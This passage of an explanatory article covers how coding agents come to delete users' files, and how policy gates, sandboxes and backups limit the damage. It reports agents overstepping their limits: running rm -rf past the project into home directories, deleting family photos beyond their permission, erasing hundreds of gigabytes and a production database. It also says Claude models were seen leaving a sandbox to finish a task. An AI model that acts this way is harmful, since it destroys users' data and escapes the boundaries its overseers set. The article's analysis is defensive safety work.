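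Commands that stop other programs are hard to judge because they can cause damage or end it. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a second-hand account, Claude Code's safety check twice blocked the agent's attempts to stop a running deletion that destroyed part of the Mythic Society's heritage archive in Bengaluru in July 2026. But there is reason to be wary of such commands, as Anthropic credits auto mode with stopping Claude from killing processes on roughly 2,000 pods (units that run programs on a computing cluster). A policy could let an agent stop any process it started, and should never prevent the user from stopping one.

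### Written rules for a policy gate

A policy gate can also score each action against many separate rules. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested this with decision models, which take a proposed action and a list of questions and return a probability for each question without generating text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing such a gate as a product.

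The study uses 28 rule templates. By default, one blocks permanent deletion and another blocks discarding uncommitted changes. Others make the gate ask the user, for example before an agent rewrites Git history or replaces a file's contents. A few allow narrow kinds of action, such as read-only inspection. The main results cover the 23 blocking and asking rules that a model can apply to a tool call without further context.

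Beno compared two ways of writing the rules. The short version gives each rule a name and a one-sentence definition, and the long version adds examples and counterexamples. For discarding uncommitted changes, the examples include `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd`. The counterexamples include `git reset --soft` and `git clean -n`, which delete nothing.

The test data consisted of 2,643 invented tool calls, and Beno set 1,108 of them aside for the final test. Examples and counterexamples improved detection on all 23 models in this comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. For Jev 1.14, the model that Agent Approve chose for its product, the results were:

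| Measure | Definitions only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, counted per rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False alarms, counted per rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| Hazardous actions missed by every relevant rule | 3.1% | 1.3% |

The first column shows why a low false-alarm rate per rule can be misleading. Each action is checked against 23 rules, and a single false alarm interrupts it. If each rule independently gave a false alarm on 2.49 per cent of harmless actions, together they would interrupt 1 − 0.9751²³, or about 44 per cent, of those actions. The measured rate was lower, at least partly because several rules often give false alarms on the same action.

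When Beno replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions, detection by the ten strongest models changed by half a percentage point or less, so these models weren't just matching names. This is an advantage over a text pattern, which misses any wording its author didn't anticipate. On 320 calls from new scenarios, Jev 1.14's detection rate rose from 84.6 to 95.6 per cent with the longer rules, so most of the improvement carried over.

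The gate doesn't rely on the user's request, so a bad brief is less likely to affect it. It would probably have blocked the command that deleted the March exports, because the rules list `find -delete` as an example of permanent deletion. But it would also have blocked that command if the user had explicitly asked for it, because the rules classify actions by what they do, regardless of permission.

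The results come with several limits:

- All the tool calls are synthetic. GPT-6 wrote and labelled them, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. They agreed on 99.9 per cent of labels, but two models can share a mistake.
- The labels follow the boundaries in the longer rules. Some of the "misses" with short definitions may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague sentence, which would exaggerate the benefit of examples.
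- The interruption rates come from only 252 harmless actions, and Beno doesn't present them as estimates for everyday use.
- Detection fell sharply when Beno cut off actions longer than 16 KiB. In a test of 20 such actions, ten models dropped from 100 to 65.2 per cent, so a deletion near the end of a long command could go unnoticed.

### Deletions inside a script

Beno's gate can miss deletions inside a script, and so can a simple hook or a user answering a confirmation prompt. The gate's rule on permanent deletion treats writing `rm` into a script as harmless because nothing has been deleted yet. When the agent later runs the script, the gate receives only the call that runs it, which doesn't contain the `rm`.

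Claude Code's judging model receives more information. If the agent wrote the script in the same session, the earlier tool call contains the script's text, and Anthropic instructs the judge to evaluate it. But the judge doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent only reads, so it presumably can't inspect a script that was already in the repository. It may also lack the text if the main agent writes a script and a sub-agent runs it, because the sub-agent has its own history.

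A harness can also keep checking while the code runs. gradion-ai's *Approvals and permissions* describes one that intercepts each shell command inside approved code and requests separate approval for it, with the Python variables filled in. In an accident like Guillemot's, the user could see the path of the real home directory instead of a variable name. This works only if the code deletes files through the shell. Python's `shutil.rmtree` deletes them directly, so it would presumably run without a second request.

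### Why most alarms are false

Destructive commands are rare, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents run 10,000 commands, of which 10 are destructive. A check that detects 90 per cent of destructive commands catches 9. If it also flags 2 per cent of the 9,990 harmless ones, it raises about 200 false alarms, so about one alarm in 23 is for a destructive command.

The check finds nearly all the destructive commands, but if those alarms go to a user who refuses dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the user will stop only about one of the nine.

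The published rates give very different results for the same 10,000 commands:

| Check | Destructive commands caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed check (90% detection, 2% false alarms) | 9 | About 200 | 4% |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | About 9 | About 850 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | About 8 | About 40 | 17% |
| Jev 1.14, definitions only | About 10 | About 3,050 | 0.3% |
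| Jev 1.14, with examples and counterexamples | About 10 | About 480 | 2% |

Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work, while Beno deliberately included harmless actions that resemble hazards, so this isn't a fair ranking of the two systems. Jev would probably raise false alarms less often on everyday commands.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on who has to deal with it. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so 40 false alarms mean about 40 retries and few interruptions for the user. If the user has to respond to each alarm, the same 40 use up attention needed for the real ones.

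Some correct detections will also feel like false alarms. Beno's deletion rule covers `rm -rf node_modules`, although that folder usually contains only downloaded packages that a single command can restore. Exempting folders that the project can regenerate would prevent many of these interruptions. But if the gate had treated everything in `exports/` as generated, the exemption would also have let a sub-agent delete the March exports.

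## Sandboxes, backups and recovery

If a destructive command gets past every check, a sandbox can still limit what it reaches, and backups stored elsewhere determine how much work the user can recover. In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic distinguishes supervising what an agent does from restricting what it can do. The company puts most of its engineering effort into restrictions because any check that relies on a person or a model will sometimes miss something.

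### How the operating system confines a process

A program can delete a file only by sending a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A file-system sandbox adds rules that the kernel applies to these requests. The rules apply however the command is worded, so a deletion inside a test script is subject to the same rules as a plain `rm`.

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A sandboxed command can read the user's files but can write only inside the workspace (normally the project folder). It has no network access by default. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer has to ask before each harmless command.

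Windows has no equivalent that suits a coding agent, according to Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but Codex needs to work on the user's actual files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. So OpenAI built its own sandbox around an invented identity, `sandbox-write`, which may write and delete only in the project folder and any other folders the user has configured. Windows then applies two conditions to each write:

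write allowed = (the account running the command may write) AND (an identity on the sandbox's list may write)

The list includes `sandbox-write` and `Everyone`, a built-in Windows group, so a folder that `Everyone` can write to stays exposed. OpenAI's documentation page *Windows* advises users to remove the group's write permission if Codex warns them about such a folder.

These limits apply to a command and to every process that descends from it. This matters for delegation, because a harness can't always keep track of every agent. In this constructed example, a clean-up script starts a second coding agent from the command line:

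```
harness                                  outside the sandbox
└─ shell for a sub-agent's command       sandbox begins
   └─ ./clean-up.sh
      └─ another coding agent
         └─ rm -rf ../other-project      kernel refuses
```

The harness started only the shell and may have no record of the other agent. The kernel still blocks the deletion because `rm` inherited the shell's limits.

Programs already running outside the sandbox don't inherit its restrictions. An agent that can send requests to a database server can have it delete records using the server's own permissions. The sandbox also doesn't protect sub-agents from each other when they share a workspace. Even in a sandbox, Rulestack's parent agent would have deleted its sub-agent's drafts, because both were allowed to write to the same file.

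### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives its processes their own view of the file system, limited to the container's files and any folders the user shares with it. A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the host, the computer it runs on.

| | File-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
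|---|---|---|---|
| Files a command can normally see | Most of the user's files | The container's files and shared folders | The machine's files and shared folders |
| Files on the host it can delete | Those in writable folders | Those in folders shared for writing | Those in folders shared for writing |
| Kernel | The host's | Usually the host's | Its own |
| Typical drawback | Tools fail if they need to write elsewhere | The user has to install tools inside it | It takes longer to start and uses more memory |

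Anthropic uses all three. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last for one session. This prevents Claude from deleting anything on the user's computer, but also from working on the user's project there.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for Cowork than for Claude Code because many Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions, so a user who approves an exception too quickly can expose files the sandbox was protecting. In Cowork's original design, no part of the system could grant such an exception.

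Anthropic later moved the program that talks to the model outside the virtual machine, because Cowork was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. The agent's code still runs inside. Local MCP servers now run outside too, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they delete.

Anthropic names three established components that have held up in all three products: the hypervisor, gVisor (which handles a container's requests to the kernel) and seccomp (a Linux filter for such requests). In its most consequential incident, a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. That incident let data out but deleted nothing, so it is only indirect evidence about data loss. It is still a good reason to build a sandbox from established parts. Anthropic has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, so even an enforced boundary can have gaps.

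Even a working sandbox doesn't protect the folders a user shares with the agent. Docker, which sells container software, describes one such case in an article on home-directory deletions. In early 2026, Nick Davidov used Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He had allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. He recovered them because they were still within iCloud's 30-day retention period.

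Cowork can also share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. That mode would probably have saved the photos, although an agent might still overwrite a file.

### The command that ended in `~/`

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, and it ran the command described earlier, with the trailing `~/`. In the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, Claude's own diagnosis lists the desktop, documents, saved passwords and Claude's login details among the files at risk. Docker adds that Claude Code could no longer connect to Anthropic because its credentials were in the home directory.

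The user's account ran the command, and that account was allowed to delete everything in its home directory. The table shows what the same command would do elsewhere, assuming that the project is somewhere inside the home directory:

| Where the command runs | The project | The rest of the user's home directory |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the Mac | Deleted | Deleted |
| In a file-system sandbox that allows writing to the project | Deleted | Kept |
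| In a container or virtual machine whose own home directory contains the shared project | Deleted | Kept |
| In a container or virtual machine with a separate clone | Only the clone deleted | Kept |

A sandbox that lets an agent write to a project also lets it delete the project, as the second row shows. The user only wanted to remove three folders from the project, but `rm -rf` works its way through the home directory and continues past each file that the kernel stops it from deleting. When it reaches the project, the kernel allows the deletions.

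Docker, which sells the sandbox it recommends, argues that losing the workspace is harmless because the source repository can reproduce it. The repository can reproduce only work that the developer has already pushed. If the sandbox shares the developer's actual project folder, losing the workspace also destroys uncommitted edits and ignored files. Docker also offers safer arrangements, including folders that the agent can only read.

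Codex's Windows sandbox, as Wiesen describes its design, denies writes to the project's `.git` folder. If an agent deleted everything else, the developer could restore all committed files from it. But committing also requires writing to `.git`, so a sub-agent that should commit its work before reporting back needs an exception or its own clone.

A separate user account is a simpler boundary. Docker recounts an earlier report by Mike Wolak, whose Claude Code session ran `rm -rf` from the root of an Ubuntu system. The kernel blocked thousands of deletions in system folders, but the command deleted every file the user owned. In tamnd's Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a commenter suggests giving Claude its own account without administrator rights, so that the user's files are protected as Wolak's system files were. Others prefer containers because they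 don't know which of their files are writable by every account.

### Codex outside the project folder

Some Codex users on Windows have reported losing data after mistaking the project folder for a boundary. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from March 2026, the user who started the thread reported losing more than 370 GB, including personal files, programs and games. The user had added one project folder and turned on Full Access, expecting the agent to stay in that folder.

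Another user asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project and lost 700 GB. A third lost months of professional work, and a fourth lost about 240 GB from a second drive. All four had used Full Access. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that this mode isn't limited to the project and can lead to data loss. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* includes a later report from a user who had treated a folder named `00_DRAFTS` as a sandbox. Codex went up one level and deleted every folder whose name started with 0.

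The fourth user had turned on Full Access because Codex couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. A sandbox that interferes with ordinary work can lead users to turn it off. For users who only want fewer interruptions, it is safer to keep the sandbox and set the approval policy to "never". Codex then tries to complete the task within the sandbox's limits without asking for more access.

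According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), the sandbox is on by default. Its `workspace-write` mode allows writing to the project and turns the network off unless the user enables it. The network setting matters because limits on local files can't protect databases on other computers. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) includes the example of Bruno Lemos, who lost a production database when GPT-5.6 Sol decided to run destructive tests.

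Vaughan writes that none of the deletions reported in July 2026 happened with Codex's sandbox or approval prompts on. That fits OpenAI's finding that most cases involved full access without a sandbox. This doesn't show that the sandbox always worked, though. Earlier that year, a user in the forum thread reported mass deletion under default permissions, after an error message about the sandbox.

A September report in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a Mac whose Documents folder was emptied on the day Codex was installed, with Full Access off. The session log contains no command that deletes the folder, and the Trash changed before the agent ran any command. The reporter therefore suspects the app's setup process, which a sandbox around the agent's commands might not cover.

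These are users' own accounts. OpenAI staff escalated the thread and asked for logs, but two users said the deletion had destroyed theirs. Nothing in the reports suggests that sub-agents were involved, but the missing boundary would have been just as dangerous with them, because each one could have reached the same drives.

### Copies the agent can't delete

Trying to recover files after a deletion is slow and unreliable. The user who lost 370 GB bought an external drive for about €80 and started a scan that was expected to take 18 days. Another tried four recovery programs, and everything except the `.json` and `.txt` files came back corrupted. Solid-state drives often use a feature called TRIM, which tells the drive that it can erase the blocks of a deleted file. A copy made before the deletion is much more dependable, but different kinds of copy save different work:

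| Protection | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch on a remote | Commits pushed to that branch | Unpushed commits, uncommitted edits, untracked and ignored files |
| Snapshot on the same disk | All files on that part of the disk, as they were at the time | Later changes, or everything if the disk fails or someone deletes the snapshot |
| Deletion to the trash | Files and folders that the agent sent there | Overwritten files and anything deleted by another route |
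| Backup under separate credentials | All included files, as of the last backup | Later changes and excluded folders |

A remote repository keeps the commit history safe only if the agent can't rewrite that history. Branch protection can block force pushes and branch deletion, as long as the agent's credentials don't allow it to change the protection. Sub-agents can push to their own branches, which quickly copies their commits off the computer without letting them rewrite the main branch.

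Files that Git doesn't track need a separate backup. *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a packaging script that deleted folders from a user's live collection of notes. The user had asked for a rename and a release archive. Cloning the repository couldn't restore the folders because Git had ignored them.

A snapshot records the state of a disk at one moment. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take one almost instantly, because they write later changes to new blocks and leave the old ones in place. TRIM can't erase the old blocks while the snapshot exists. A commenter in tamnd's thread proposes taking a snapshot before every command that changes files. If rulestack's harness had taken one before `git rebase --skip`, it would have contained all 25 drafts, which the previous night's backup would have missed. The agent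 must not be able to delete the snapshots.

Moving files to the trash instead of deleting them makes mistaken deletions easy to undo. Some people in the same thread replace `rm` with a command that does this. But a Python program can still delete files directly, and `git reset --hard` overwrites text without sending the old version to the trash. An agent asked to free disk space also has a reason to empty the trash afterwards.

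A backup protects against the most kinds of data loss, provided that the agent can't reach it. One commenter in tamnd's thread had heard of people who accidentally deleted their backups along with their files because the backup drive was connected as an ordinary folder. Having a second computer fetch the files, using credentials the agent doesn't have, is safer. After an agent deleted a project's `.git` folder, a user in the Codex thread set up this kind of backup, which another computer on the network runs every ten minutes.

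If backups run every *T* hours and a deletion can happen at any time, the user loses the changes from the last *T*/2 hours on average. That is five minutes for a ten-minute schedule and 12 hours for a daily one. The backup also has to keep older versions, or the next run after an unnoticed deletion may replace the good copy with an empty folder. Synchronised folders have the same problem, since they can copy a deletion to every connected device. One Codex user recovered files with the synchronisation program Syncthing and a network drive, but only because an intact copy still existed.

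Recovering from a deletion can take hours even with a complete backup. Another user in the thread had backed up everything and lost no data, but spent about six hours restoring the computer.

### Who is responsible for the loss

After the deletion of 48,218 files in September 2026, TechRadar quoted an automatic summary of the Reddit comments that called the loss "a major skill issue". The developer partly agreed, admitting in an archived copy of the post to "not properly using GitHub or another method for immediate corrections". Tom's Hardware similarly noted that Guillemot had many agents running but no daily backup.

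The best argument for this view is that a backup works whatever caused the loss, whether a failed disk, a stolen laptop, the developer's own typing mistake or an agent. Only the user knows which files are irreplaceable, and no sandbox can protect files that the task requires the agent to change. Many users had also turned off protection despite a warning, such as the word "dangerously" in the name of Claude Code's option for skipping permission checks.

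Using GitHub would have protected less than the commenters suggested. The developer's surviving Git index listed 7,221 files, so more than 40,000 of the deleted files weren't in it. Some of those may have been Git's own stored objects, which a clone would have replaced. The rest would have needed a separate backup.

The opposing argument is that developers of coding agents can predict these losses. A user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* points out that moving files, clearing caches and deleting folders are tasks such agents are sold to do. The user therefore expects a strict project boundary by default, confirmation before recursive deletion, use of the recycle bin, a preview of large deletions, and a Stop button that ends every running process. A warning lets the company say it told the user, but doesn't make the design safe. The company can also fix a default once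 for everyone, including beginners who don't yet know they need a backup.

Codex's sandbox, however, is on by default, so the users who chose Full Access had turned it off themselves, though the first thought Full Access applied only to the project, and the fourth chose it because the sandbox blocked normal work. Commenters in tamnd's thread also say that approving each command removes most of the benefit of an agent. A safe default therefore protects people only if they can work with it and understand what turning it off will do. Claude Code's sandbox was still opt-in more than six months after its release, when gentic.news covered a guide to the tool's deletions in 2026.

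Companies can also make full access less dangerous without removing it. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. In the September case, the script was still at fault for following junctions out of a test folder even though the developer had no backup, but the developer needed a backup anyway because disks can fail.

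The case against the companies is strongest when an agent deletes files outside the project. Few coding tasks require this, and the harness can block such deletions without knowing what the files contain. Inside the project, an agent often has to delete files to do its job, and a fixed boundary can't let it delete an obsolete export while protecting one that the user corrected by hand. The user needs a copy of those files, although the harness could make one automatically before each risky command.
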